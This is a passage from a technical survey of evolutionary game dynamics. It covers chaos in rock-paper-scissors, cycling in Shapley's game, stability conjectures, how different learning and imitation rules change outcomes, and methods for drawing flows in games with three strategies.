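With two strategies on each side, the state space is a square, and smooth flows in a plane cannot be chaotic. With three strategies on each side, the state space has four dimensions, the smallest number in which a system with a Hamiltonian can be chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in a version of rock-paper-scissors. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, but a tie gives the row player ε and the column player −ε, where ε lies between −1 and 1.

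| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | ε, −ε | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | ε, −ε | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | ε, −ε |

They suggest the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. The audience prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports, and ε reflects which company makes the better programme when both choose the same kind.

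For every ε, the only equilibrium has all shares at one third. The game is zero-sum, so the sum of the logarithms of all six shares stays constant. To detect chaos, Sato and colleagues calculated *Lyapunov exponents*, the average exponential rates at which nearby trajectories separate. A positive exponent means that tiny differences between starting states grow until the trajectories no longer resemble each other. In the runs below, half of each population starts with rock. The rest of the column population starts equally divided between paper and scissors, while almost none of the row population starts with paper.

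| Row population's initial share of paper | Largest exponent, ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The true Lyapunov exponents at ε = 0 are zero, so computed values of 0.001 show the size of the numerical error. Without a payoff for ties (ε = 0), the simulated trajectories wind regularly around doughnut-shaped surfaces. As ε grows, some of these surfaces break up and trajectories wander over a larger region. Regular and chaotic trajectories are so finely interwoven that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given starting state will produce.

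Sato and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that people will learn to play an equilibrium. A player with even a crude ability to extrapolate could exploit an opponent whose learning followed a regular cycle, but chaotic learning is hard to extrapolate. The exponents suggest a weaker conclusion for the short term. At a rate of 0.049, a forecasting error takes about 47 units of time to grow tenfold, while a small oscillation around the equilibrium takes about 11, so someone who could measure the current shares accurately would still have time to profit from a forecast.

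In this chaos, the trajectories are recurrent, their divergence from equilibrium stays constant, and their average payoffs equal the equilibrium payoffs. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts this with a model of learning in large steps, where players in chaos earn less on average than they would at equilibrium.

If the two tie payoffs, ε_x for the row player and ε_y for the column player, do not add up to zero, the game is no longer zero-sum. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium then satisfy

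λ² = [ε_x ε_y − 3 ± i√3(ε_x + ε_y)]/9.

The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are purely imaginary only if the tie payoffs ε_x and ε_y sum to zero. Otherwise some have positive real parts, and the equilibrium is unstable. With tie payoffs of −0.1 and 0.05, deviations grow at a rate of only 0.008 per unit of time. In the simulations by Sato and colleagues, play approaches a heteroclinic cycle on the boundary, switching from rock to paper to scissors and staying near each for longer and longer. With 0.1 and −0.05, play also moves towards the boundary, but it stays near each strategy for irregular lengths of time.

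### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley published the classic example of learning that fails to settle in 1964. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, describe how it overturned the belief that learning would naturally lead players to a Nash equilibrium. Shapley's subject was *fictitious play*, in which each player chooses a best response to the other's past play, but the replicator equations behave in much the same way. The simplest version of the game has these payoffs:

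| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's number, and the column player wants to be one step ahead. At the only equilibrium, each strategy has a one-third share of its population, and each player's expected payoff is 1/3. The four eigenvalues there are 1/6 ± 0.289i and −1/6 ± 0.289i, so most small deviations spiral outwards, growing by a factor of e every 6 units of time.

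From (1, 1), the column population does better with column 2. Once it has moved there, the row population does better with row 2, and so on through six outcomes:

(1, 1) → (1, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 3) → (3, 3) → (3, 1) → (1, 1).

These six corners and the edges that join them form a heteroclinic cycle, and interior trajectories that start near it converge to it. Play never stops at a corner, but each stay near one lasts longer than the one before. Near (1, 2), for example, row 2 earns 1 more than row 1, so its share grows exponentially relative to row 1's. But row 2 became extremely rare while other rows were earning more, so it takes time to become common again.

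Adding up these gains and losses shows that, once the stays are long, each lasts about as long as the stays one and three steps earlier combined. The stays therefore grow longer by a factor r per step, where r³ = r² + 1, so r ≈ 1.466. Each circuit of six steps takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before it.

Because of that growth, the time averages do not converge. When each stay ends, it has taken up about 32 per cent of all the time that has passed, so it pulls the averages towards its own corner. The average share of each row keeps swinging between 13 and 59 per cent. The earlier proof fails here because the shares have no positive lower bound. The logarithms of their ratios grow in proportion to T, so they do not vanish when divided by T.

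Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, showed that for almost all starting states near an attracting cycle of this kind, the time averages do not converge but spiral towards the boundary of a polygon. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that in Shapley's game best-response learning approaches the same polygon. Its six corners are the time averages when play leaves each of the six strategy pairs on the cycle. When play leaves (1, 2), for instance, the row averages are about (0.59, 0.13, 0.28) and the column averages about (0.41, 0.41, 0.19). Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007) later explained more generally why the two dynamics agree in this way.

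Both populations earn more near the cycle than at the equilibrium. Near the cycle, one population or the other is almost always earning 1, so their average payoffs add up to 1, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. Each population's average swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, above the 1/3 it would earn at the equilibrium.

### Purely imaginary eigenvalues are not enough

In Shapley's game, the eigenvalues alone show that the equilibrium is unstable. If an equilibrium's eigenvalues are all purely imaginary, its stability depends on the nonlinear terms, which determine whether nearby oscillations slowly grow.

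Such games are common, and most of them are not rescaled zero-sum games. Suppose a game with three strategies on each side has eigenvalues ±iω₁ and ±iω₂, with different frequencies ω₁ and ω₂. If a small change in the payoffs moved iω₁ to a + iω, with a not zero, the symmetry of the eigenvalues would require another at −a + iω. There is no second eigenvalue nearby to play that part, so the pair stays on the imaginary axis. (In Rock–Paper–Scissors the two frequencies are equal, which is why an imbalance in the ties could destabilise the equilibrium at once.)

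Hofbauer worked out what the nonlinear terms do. Let r and s be the squared sizes of the two oscillations. Close to the equilibrium, in suitable coordinates and unless the frequencies form certain simple ratios,

dr/dt = r(αr − 2βs), ds/dt = s(βs − 2αr),

where α and β are numbers that depend on the payoffs. If α is positive, the first oscillation grows when it occurs alone, and if β is positive, the second one does. If both are negative, each dies out alone, but together they can reinforce each other. When αr = βs, the equations become dr/dt = −αr² and ds/dt = −βs², so both grow. Some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the equilibrium therefore move away from it whenever α and β are both non-zero.

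Hofbauer calculated that α and β are both non-zero for all but exceptional choices of the two payoff matrices. A theorem by Floris Takens ensures that the neglected terms do not change the conclusion. In rescaled zero-sum games, both numbers are zero because these games have a conserved quantity.

The instability is easy to miss in a simulation because an oscillation's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, so halving the initial deviation quadruples the time it takes to double. Hofbauer also found that when an equilibrium is unstable, the states near it do not always all move to the boundary. For payoffs close to those at which α or β changes sign, he expects a set of starting states with positive volume to stay near the equilibrium forever, with both regular and chaotic motion.

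### Are zero-sum games the only stable case?

These results led Hofbauer and Sigmund to conjecture that an isolated interior equilibrium is Lyapunov stable (populations that start near it stay near it) only if it is a Nash–Pareto pair. In a Nash–Pareto pair, the two sides cannot both gain by deviating together. Hofbauer and Sigmund had already shown that a bimatrix game has an interior Nash–Pareto pair exactly when it is a rescaled zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. If the conjecture is true, only rescaled zero-sum games can have a Lyapunov stable isolated interior equilibrium.

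For two strategies on each side, the conjecture follows from the classification of phase portraits, since only the games with closed loops have a stable isolated interior equilibrium. For three strategies each, Hofbauer's calculation confirms it for generic payoffs. Exceptional cases remain unresolved, such as a game in which α and β vanish although it is not a rescaled zero-sum game. Stability would then depend on higher-order terms. For four or more strategies, Hofbauer saw no straightforward way to extend the calculation, and no proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since.

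Hofbauer similarly conjectured that, under best-response learning, a unique interior equilibrium can be stable only if the game is zero-sum or can be rescaled to be zero-sum. The conjecture was still open when *Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010) appeared.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) gives the conjecture some support. For games with any number of players, it defines *uniform stability*, a condition involving the second derivatives of the payoffs around an equilibrium. It proves that if a mixed equilibrium meets this condition throughout its neighbourhood, the players cannot all gain by deviating together, once the part of each player's payoff that their own choice does not affect has been removed. The theorem does not settle the conjecture, because uniform stability covers a broad family of learning rules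 and is a stronger requirement than stability under the replicator equations.

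## Does the outcome depend on how strategies spread?

The preserved volume, the conserved quantities and the closed loops all follow from the replicator equations. Nobody observes these equations directly, so a modeller has to derive how strategy shares move from how people copy, learn or inherit their behaviour. Several different processes lead to exactly the replicator equations, but small changes to these processes lead to different equations. Matching Pennies is the most sensitive test of such changes because its loops neither grow nor shrink under the replicator equations.

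### Three routes to the same equations

Suppose that members of the row population occasionally compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of their own population. If the other person earns more, they copy that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit this *proportional imitation rule* to Karl Schlag. Users of row k meet users of row i at a rate proportional to x_k x_i, so the net flow from k to i is x_k x_i [(Ay)_i − (Ay)_k], in suitable units of time. A negative value means that members move from i to k. Adding up the flows from all other rows gives

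dx_i/dt = x_i Σ x_k [(Ay)_i − (Ay)_k] = x_i [(Ay)_i − x·Ay].

In the first example of the concert game, half of the row population earned 2.4 and the other half 0.4, so the flow is 0.5 × 0.5 × (2.4 − 0.4) = 0.5, as before. If one population makes these comparisons more often than the other, it adapts faster, which changes the basins of attraction.

The second process is trial and error by a single player, so x_i is now the probability that this player uses row i. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After playing row i and receiving a payoff r, the player moves x_i a fraction θr of the way towards 1 and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. With probability x_i the player uses row i, and x_i rises by θ(Ay)_i(1 − x_i) on average. With probability x_k the player uses another row k, and x_i falls by θ(Ay)_k x_i on average. The expected change is therefore

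θ x_i [(Ay)_i − x·Ay].

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin established this link between reinforcement and the replicator equations in 1997. The link concerns expected changes. If θ is small, actual play stays close to the replicator path for a long time, but the random steps eventually add up.

In the third process, a player keeps a running total U_i of what each row i would have earned so far and chooses row i with probability proportional to e^(U_i). Then log(x_i/x_k) = U_i − U_k, which changes at the rate (Ay)_i − (Ay)_k, and this is the ratio form of the replicator equations. The method is known as *exponential weights*. If all totals start at zero, it guarantees that the player's earnings never fall more than log n behind those of the best single row in hindsight, where n is the number of rows, whatever the opponent does. This is because the logarithm of Σ e^(U_k) starts at log n, rises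 at the rate at which the player earns payoff, and is never smaller than the largest total. In Matching Pennies, the shortfall is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, however long the game lasts.

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, study a family of such rules, called *follow the regularized leader*. A player using one of these rules weighs accumulated payoffs against a penalty on extreme choices, and each penalty function gives a different rule. All of these rules limit the shortfall in the same way.

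The three processes need different information. An imitator must see one other person's payoff, a reinforcement learner needs to know only their own, and a player using exponential weights must also know what their unused strategies would have earned.

### Other ways of imitating

Imitators might react more or less than proportionally to a payoff difference. Rieder (2009), in *Evolutionary Games and Imitation Dynamics*, studies rules in which the probability of copying someone with a higher payoff is proportional to some power α of the difference. Setting α = 1 gives the replicator equations, and with α = 0 people copy anyone with a higher payoff, however small the difference. Rieder proves that in every two-by-two game without ties, all these rules give the same kind of phase portrait as the replicator equations, including closed loops in games like Matching Pennies.

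Let u and v be the logarithms of the ratio of heads to tails in the row and column populations. When α = 0, u rises at rate 1 while most column members show heads and falls at rate 1 otherwise. Meanwhile, v falls at rate 1 while most row members show heads and rises at rate 1 otherwise. The sum |u| + |v| therefore stays constant, so the loops are diamonds when plotted in u and v.

With more strategies, the shape of the imitation rule matters more. A rule is *payoff-monotone* if, within each population, a strategy with a higher payoff always has a higher growth rate. Every such rule eliminates any strategy that earns less than another pure strategy whatever the other population plays. A strategy dominated only by a mixture may survive.

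In an earlier example, the rows earned (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) against two columns, and an equal mixture of the first two rows dominated the third. Suppose that growth depends on the square root of the payoff, so that people respond less and less to extra gains. When 99 per cent of the column population uses column 1, the square roots of the first two rows' payoffs average 0.95, and the third row's is 1. The third row then gains on the other two, as measured by the ratio that always fell under the replicator equations. The third row can also gain in the long run if the column population keeps swinging between nearly all column 1 and nearly all column 2. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that every rule of this type whose response function is not convex, such as the square root, allows strictly dominated strategies to survive in some games.

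### Dividing by the average payoff

John Maynard Smith proposed a version of the equations in which each population's rates of change are divided by its average payoff:

dx_i/dt = x_i [(Ay)_i − x·Ay]/(C + x·Ay)

dy_j/dt = y_j [(x·B)_j − x·By]/(C + x·By).

The constant C is a background payoff that keeps the denominators positive. This form is natural if payoffs are numbers of offspring, because a strategy's share in the next generation is its present share times its payoff divided by the average payoff. In a single population, the division only changes how fast the population moves along its path, but with two populations the denominators differ, so the path changes too.

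In Matching Pennies, the row population's average payoff is m = (2x − 1)(2y − 1) and the column population's is −m. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which the replicator equations conserve, now obeys

d/dt log[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)] = 4m²/(C² − m²).

This is positive except when one of the shares is one half, which happens only for an instant at each crossing. The product therefore keeps rising towards its maximum at the centre, and the mixed equilibrium attracts every interior state. At each point of a loop, the division slows the winning population, which is moving away from one half, and speeds up the losing population, which is moving towards it.

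The attraction is weak near the centre, where m is tiny. With C = 2, swings of 10 percentage points around one half take about 48 circuits to shrink to 5 points. An observer who saw only a few circuits could hardly tell them from closed loops.

Imitation can also lead to Maynard Smith's equations. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a model in which each imitator observes several people instead of one, and the model approaches those equations as the number observed grows. In cyclic two-by-two games, observing two people is enough to make the mixed equilibrium attracting.

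Hofbauer notes that under these equations, an interior equilibrium of a constant-sum game attracts all interior states. This is not true of every game with purely imaginary eigenvalues, because when C is large the two denominators are nearly equal, and the slow nonlinear instability described in the previous section can be stronger than the attraction. Other ways of rescaling the two speeds make interior equilibria unstable and drive almost all trajectories to the boundary.

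Dividing by average payoffs also changes the basins of attraction. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, model two species that interact in groups of three, with one member of one species meeting two of the other. Generous individuals pay a cost, and a group produces a benefit only if it has enough of them. When one species needs one generous member and the other needs two, the replicator equations without the division have a region of closed loops, and nearly all other starting states lead to the same corner. With the division, the centre of the loops becomes an attractor, and that corner's basin is much smaller. Gokhale and Traulsen conclude that the choice between the two versions depends on the system being modelled.

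### Exploration and mutation

A player with exponential weights remembers every past payoff equally well. Suppose instead that the running totals fade at a rate T, so that dU_i/dt = (Ay)_i − T U_i. With u and v again the logarithms of the ratios of shares,

du/dt = f(v) − Tu, dv/dt = g(u) − Tv,

where f and g are the payoff differences, as before. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each strategy's value, leads to the same equations if the player updates all the estimates at the same rate and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to e^(estimate/T). Time then has to be measured in suitable units. The parameter T measures exploration, the tendency to try strategies that currently look worse.

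Each log ratio now grows more slowly the larger it is, so the divergence is −T(n + m − 2) instead of zero. Volume therefore shrinks, and the argument that ruled out interior attractors no longer applies. In Matching Pennies, the eigenvalues at the centre change from ±i to −T ± i. With T = 0.1, the swings shrink by nearly half on each circuit. The function that was constant along the old loops can be used to show that every starting state leads to the centre.

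In games where the mixed equilibrium has equal shares, exploration subtracts T from every eigenvalue. In the two-population Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, the eigenvalues without exploration were ±1/2, so the state with half Hawks in both populations becomes stable when T is above 1/2. In Shapley's game, the unstable eigenvalues had real part 1/6, so the mixed equilibrium attracts nearby states when T is above 1/6.

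Exploration also keeps every strategy in use. At a rest point, the log ratio of two strategies' shares equals their payoff difference divided by T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 0.5, about 10 per cent of each population cooperates. In the concert game with the same T, the attractor near (Bach, Bach) has about 0.3 per cent of the row population and 1.9 per cent of the column population going to Stravinsky. When T is small, each strict equilibrium still has an attractor near it, slightly inside the corner.

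Mutation has a similar effect. If members switch to each strategy at a small constant rate ε, the eigenvalues at the centre of Matching Pennies become approximately −2ε ± i. Mutation also reintroduces absent strategies, which removes the rest points that are not Nash equilibria, such as the mismatched corners of the concert game. Hofbauer and Sigmund use such a mutation term to prove that every symmetric game has a Nash equilibrium, by showing that the rest points of the modified equations approach a Nash equilibrium as ε tends to zero. In games that are not rescaled zero-sum, however, Hofbauer expects the stabilised equilibrium to have only a small basin of attraction, because the nonlinear terms still push larger oscillations outwards.

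Best-response learning also ends the cycling. In Matching Pennies, it makes the sum |1 − 2x| + |1 − 2y| fall at a rate equal to its current value, so the sum shrinks by 63 per cent in each unit of time.

### Moving at the same time or in turn

Continuous time is an assumption, and it may not fit insects that have one generation a year or firms that revise prices once a month. In the discrete version of exponential weights, each population adds η times the current payoff difference to its log ratio at every step. If both populations update at the same time, this is Euler's method applied to the log ratios, so the loops in Matching Pennies become outward spirals.

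Near the centre, the swings grow by a factor of about e^(πη) per circuit, an increase of 37 per cent when η = 0.1 and 3 per cent when η = 0.01. Smaller steps delay the escape but cannot prevent it.

In the discrete version of Maynard Smith's equations, each strategy's share is multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in cyclic two-by-two games, the mixed equilibrium repels all other interior states when both populations update together. In continuous time, the equilibrium attracts those states. The discrete version differs because taking finite steps moves the state outward more than dividing by the average payoff moves it inward.

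The alternating updates that Hofbauer recommends for simulations avoid this outward drift. Each half-step shifts one population's log ratios by an amount that depends only on the other population, so it preserves volume exactly. Engineers and physicists have long used the same alternation to simulate mechanical systems.

Near the centre of Matching Pennies, alternating updates make the state rotate without spiralling in or out, if the steps are not too large. Hofbauer was somewhat surprised that his simulated orbits seemed to stay on smooth closed curves further out too, because area-preserving maps usually have chaotic regions between their closed curves. He proved that volume is preserved but did not prove that the orbits stay on closed curves.

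Whether two populations with discrete generations keep cycling or lose strategies may therefore depend on whether they reproduce in the same season, even if the payoffs and the strength of selection are the same.

### Finite populations

In a finite population, chance can eliminate a strategy even when the equations predict endless cycling. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (Claussen, 2007) analyses Matching Pennies between N males and N females, calling the game the Battle of the Sexes, after Dawkins. It tracks the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is largest at the centre and zero once either population has lost a strategy.

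In one version, a randomly chosen individual compares payoffs with another member of the same sex and switches to the other's strategy with probability ½[1 + w(difference in payoffs)], where w is the strength of selection. For large N, this process leads to the replicator equations. Claussen's formulas imply that the product falls on average by a fraction 2/N² at each update, whatever w is, even when there is no selection (w = 0) and strategies spread by chance. With 100 males and 100 females (N = 100), the expected product halves about every 35 generations.

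Claussen proves a similar result for a wide class of rules based on the payoff difference between two individuals. The drift averaged over all possible states equals the drift without selection.

The outcome is different for the *Moran process*, a standard model in genetics. An individual now reproduces in proportion to its own payoff relative to the average of its population, and its offspring replaces a random member. For large N this process leads to Maynard Smith's equations, with C = (1 − w)/w, so the population feels an inward pull as well as random drift. Averaged over all states and for weak selection, the product changes at each update by

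w²/(450N) − 1/(18N²).

The two terms cancel at N = 25/w². Below this size, the populations tend to drift outwards and lose strategies, and above it they tend to move inwards. With w = 0.1 the threshold is 2,500 individuals of each sex. In simulations with w = 0.5, populations of 50 lost a strategy after a few generations, while populations of 10,000 spiralled towards the centre.

The threshold is approximate because a population does not visit all states equally often. The inward pull vanishes at the centre, so even large populations keep fluctuating around the equilibrium. In a population of any size, a rare run of chance events eventually eliminates a strategy, though this may take extremely long.

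Claussen also tested which feature of the Moran process causes the reversal. When he subtracted the average payoff instead of dividing by it, the reversal disappeared. Comparing oneself with the whole population is therefore not enough to cause it, and the response must also be nonlinear.

### Logarithmic payoffs and Bayesian learning

Under all the changes so far, defection remains dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma and spreads, at least on average. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues studied a change that makes cooperation spread instead. It starts from Bayes's rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the probabilities to total one. Exponential weights do the same with strategies, using the exponential of the payoff as the likelihood. The replicator equations can therefore describe a reasoner who treats strategies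 as hypotheses and payoffs as log-likelihoods.

This reading works only for some games. Suppose row i stands for the hypothesis that the opponent chooses column k with probability p_i(k), and a_ik is the logarithm of this probability plus a constant that may differ between columns. If row i dominates row j, then p_i(k) must be larger than p_j(k) for every k, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities must total one. For a player with two strategies, the reading fails only when one strategy dominates the other, but with more strategies it can fail even when none is dominated.

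An alternative proposed by Nihat Ay and Ionas Erb in 2005 works in every game. It replaces the expected payoff Σ a_ik y_k with

Σ a_ik log y_k.

This is the log probability of seeing the opponent choose each column k exactly a_ik times, in a given order, if the opponent's mixture is y. The payoffs now serve as counts of predicted events. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' setting, one agent is planning its move before anyone has acted, x represents its intentions, and y is its forecast of the opponent.

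The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a row with larger entries receives a lower score. Informally, a hypothesis that predicts more events is less likely to be right about all of them. If one row dominates another, its share therefore falls relative to the other's at every interior state. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, when the opponent cooperates with probability y, the log ratio of cooperation to defection changes at the rate

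−2 log y − log(1 − y).

This is never less than 1.91, so every interior trajectory ends in mutual cooperation. In the Harmony game, the same mechanism leads both players to defect, even though cooperating is dominant.

For two-by-two games, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show which flows change. In the notation of the earlier classification, the expected-payoff advantage of row 1 is a1 when the opponent always uses column 1 and −a2 when the opponent always uses column 2. With logarithmic payoffs, the advantage is a1 log y − a2 log(1 − y), which has the sign of a2 near column 1 and of −a1 near column 2. If a1 and a2 have the same sign, these signs match the original ones, so coordination games keep their two attractors and cyclic games keep their closed loops. If a1 and a2 have opposite signs, one strategy is dominant and the signs of its advantage reverse.

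Even where the qualitative picture stays the same, the numerical values change. In a Stag Hunt where hunting stag pays 5 or 0 and hunting hare always pays 3, the saddle shifts from 0.60 to 0.43. The stag equilibrium's basin then covers more than half of the square, although hare is still risk dominant. In Matching Pennies the equations become du/dt = 2v and dv/dt = −2u, so the orbits are circles in log-ratio coordinates and all have the same period. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest this as a behavioural test.

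| Range of shares on the loop | Replicator equations | Copying anyone who earns more | Logarithmic payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very close to 50% | 6.3 | close to 0 | 3.1 |
| 10% to 90% | 8.0 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| 1% to 99% | 12.1 | 18.4 | 3.1 |

The units of time differ between the columns, so only the change within each column is informative. All three rules give closed loops, but an experiment could distinguish them by measuring how the period depends on the size of the swings.

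Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the result as a possible mechanism by which learning could create cooperation in some games and destroy it in others, not as an argument that Bayesian reasoners ought to cooperate. They stress that nobody has yet identified a learning algorithm that follows these equations on average. Their model also leaves out exploration and the sampling of rewards.

The reversal also depends on whether the likelihood accounts for the order in which the predicted events occur. If the agent ignores this order, each row's score gains a constant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this constant favours defection by 1.79, slightly less than cooperation's smallest lead of 1.91. Raising every payoff by 20 should be strategically irrelevant, but it increases defection's advantage from the constant to 1.98, and cooperation no longer spreads from every state.

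Random payoffs can also favour a dominated strategy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a result by Lorens Imhof on the Prisoner's Dilemma with fluctuating payoffs. Fluctuations reduce a strategy's long-run growth by half their variance, so cooperation takes over if defection's payoff varies enough. With the payoffs above, its variance must exceed cooperation's by more than 4.

### Which results carry over

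Strict equilibria remain attractors under every payoff-monotone rule, because the earlier argument uses only the ranking of payoffs near the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that a stable rest point must still be a Nash equilibrium under these rules. The logarithmic version is not monotone in expected payoffs, so it can turn mutual defection from an attractor into a repeller.

The other half of the earlier theorem, that only strict equilibria attract, is less general. Maynard Smith's equations are payoff-monotone, yet under them the centre of Matching Pennies attracts. The theorem does hold for the family of rules that Abbadi and colleagues study, in which a player's accumulated payoffs change at a rate that depends only on what the other side does, as in the log-ratio form of the replicator equations.

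Hofbauer shows that at an interior equilibrium, apart from degenerate cases, the eigenvalues under any smooth payoff-monotone rule are those of the replicator equations, all multiplied by the same positive number. The saddle in the concert game and the unstable spiral in Shapley's game therefore stay unstable under all these rules. The choice of rule can affect stability near the equilibrium only when all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, as in Matching Pennies. Nearby populations may then approach the equilibrium, circle it or leave, depending on the rule.

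Hofbauer and Sigmund report that, for a single population, no rule reaches equilibrium in every game if it always moves towards better replies and varies continuously with the payoffs.

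## Why are the flows hard to draw with three or more strategies?

A square can show the full flow of a game with two strategies per population because that flow has only two dimensions. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) notes that each population adds one dimension fewer than it has strategies, so adding even one strategy to either population gives the flow too many dimensions to draw in full on a flat page.

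The state space of a 2 × 3 game is a triangular prism, which can still be drawn. The column population's mixture is a point in the triangular cross-section, and the row population's share x runs along the length. In an example from Tuyls and colleagues, the column player of the concert game may also stay at home and listen to the radio. Each of the prism's three rectangular sides shows the 2 × 2 game that remains when the column player drops one strategy, and the side without the radio is the familiar square. The boundary between two basins is a surface, which hides whatever lies behind it. The state space has four dimensions in a 3 × 3 game and eighteen in a 10 × 10 game.

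### Counting the rest points

The number of rest points grows much faster than the number of dimensions. At a rest point, all the rows in use earn the same, and so do all the columns in use. If k rows and l columns are in use, the rows give k − 1 equations for the l − 1 free column shares, and the columns give l − 1 equations for the k − 1 free row shares. Without ties in the payoffs, both sets have a solution only if k = l, and then there is at most one. Adding up the ways to choose k rows and k columns gives at most

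C(n + m, n) − 1

rest points, where C(n + m, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from n + m. For a 3 × 3 game this makes 9 corners, 9 points that mix two strategies on each side and 1 interior point.

Many of these candidates fail because some of the solved shares are negative. Song and colleagues show that if all payoffs are independent draws from a normal distribution, a 2 × 2 game has an interior rest point with probability 1/4. This agrees with the earlier table, where 4 of the 16 sign patterns have a mixed equilibrium. With k strategies on each side, all sign patterns among the k solved column shares are equally likely. They can be rescaled into proper shares only if they all have the same sign, which has probability 2/2^k. The row shares must meet the same condition, so the rest point exists with probability 4^(1−k).

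| Game | Dimensions | Most isolated rest points | Average number in a random game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 2 × 3 | 3 | 9 | 6.75 |
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 19 | 11.3 |
| 10 × 10 | 18 | 184,755 | about 2,490 |

A list of rest points is therefore still readable for a 3 × 3 game but not for a 10 × 10 game. A reader also cannot look up the right picture in a catalogue. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026) report in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* that a single population has 4 types of flow with two strategies and 49 with three, and that nobody has completed the classification for four. With four strategies, the state space of a single population has three dimensions, the same number as the prism.

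### Why two triangles are not enough

Two triangles side by side, one for each population, fail to show the flows of a 3 × 3 game clearly, as an example from Tuyls and colleagues illustrates. They used a learning algorithm to generate three strategies for each player of Leduc poker, a six-card game used to test AI. The table gives the row player's average winnings, which are the column player's losses.

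| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| **Row 2** | 0.64 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| **Row 3** | 0.79 | 1.06 | −0.37 |

If a third of the row population uses each row, that population is at the centre of its triangle, but the arrow to draw there depends on the mix of strategies in the column population.

| Column shares | Payoffs of rows 1, 2, 3 | Average | Change in the shares of rows 1, 2, 3 |
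|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.115, 0.464, 0.701 | 0.350 | −0.155, +0.038, +0.117 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.053, −0.201, −0.111 | −0.086 | +0.046, −0.038, −0.008 |

In the first case the row population moves away from row 1, and in the second it moves towards it. Both arrows are correct, but the triangle can show only one of them at that point. Two trajectories can pass through the centre of the row triangle in different directions, so their drawn paths cross, although the full trajectories never meet in four dimensions. The same happens when the Matching Pennies loop is flattened onto its horizontal axis. The row population passes one half on its way up when most column members show heads, and on its way down when most show tails.

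Holding y fixed gives a picture with a single arrow at each point, but it shows very little. The row payoffs are then constant, so each share x_i changes in proportion to e^((Ay)_i t), rescaled so that the shares sum to 1, and every interior path goes to the best reply to y. Cycles, spirals and separatrices can't appear because they need y to change. In the poker game, every interior path would go to row 3 in the first triangle and to row 1 in the second. No choice of y sends the flow to row 2, because a mixture of 15 per cent row 1 and 85 per cent row 3 earns more than row 2 against every column.

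Tuyls and colleagues point out one exception. If the column population is at its part of an equilibrium, the rows in use earn the same payoff, so the row population stays still. Their method of counterpart games, described in the next section, uses this fact to find equilibria from smaller plots.

### What the substitutes leave out

Tuyls and colleagues made a film of the poker game, in which the column population's triangle changes as a dot marking the row population's mixture moves. The column population's arrows lead to column 1 if at least about 80 per cent of the row population uses row 1, and otherwise to column 3. Each frame is accurate for the instant it depicts. But the film-maker chooses the dot's route instead of computing it from the equations, so the film shows how each side would respond and leaves out the path the two follow together. One film covers only one route through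 the row triangle, and covering the whole triangle in steps of 10 percentage points takes 66 frames.

Paired trajectories show how the state moves over time. Each triangle shows one population's curve, and matching colours mark the same moments on both, so all four coordinates of the state can be read off at any time. Each pair of curves covers only one starting state. A few pairs are legible, but twenty become a tangle, and the plot doesn't show where states between the curves would go. If the stays near corners keep lengthening, as in Shapley's game, the colours should follow the logarithm of time, because on a linear scale the last three stays would take up about two thirds of the colour range.

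Another method is to draw the flow on the boundary of the state space exactly. A strategy that is absent from a population stays absent, so any two rows and two columns form a square on which the flow is that of a 2 × 2 game. A 3 × 3 game has nine such squares. Their edges are the 18 lines along which one population switches between two strategies while the other uses only one. The arrows on these edges make up the preference graph, which a later section describes.

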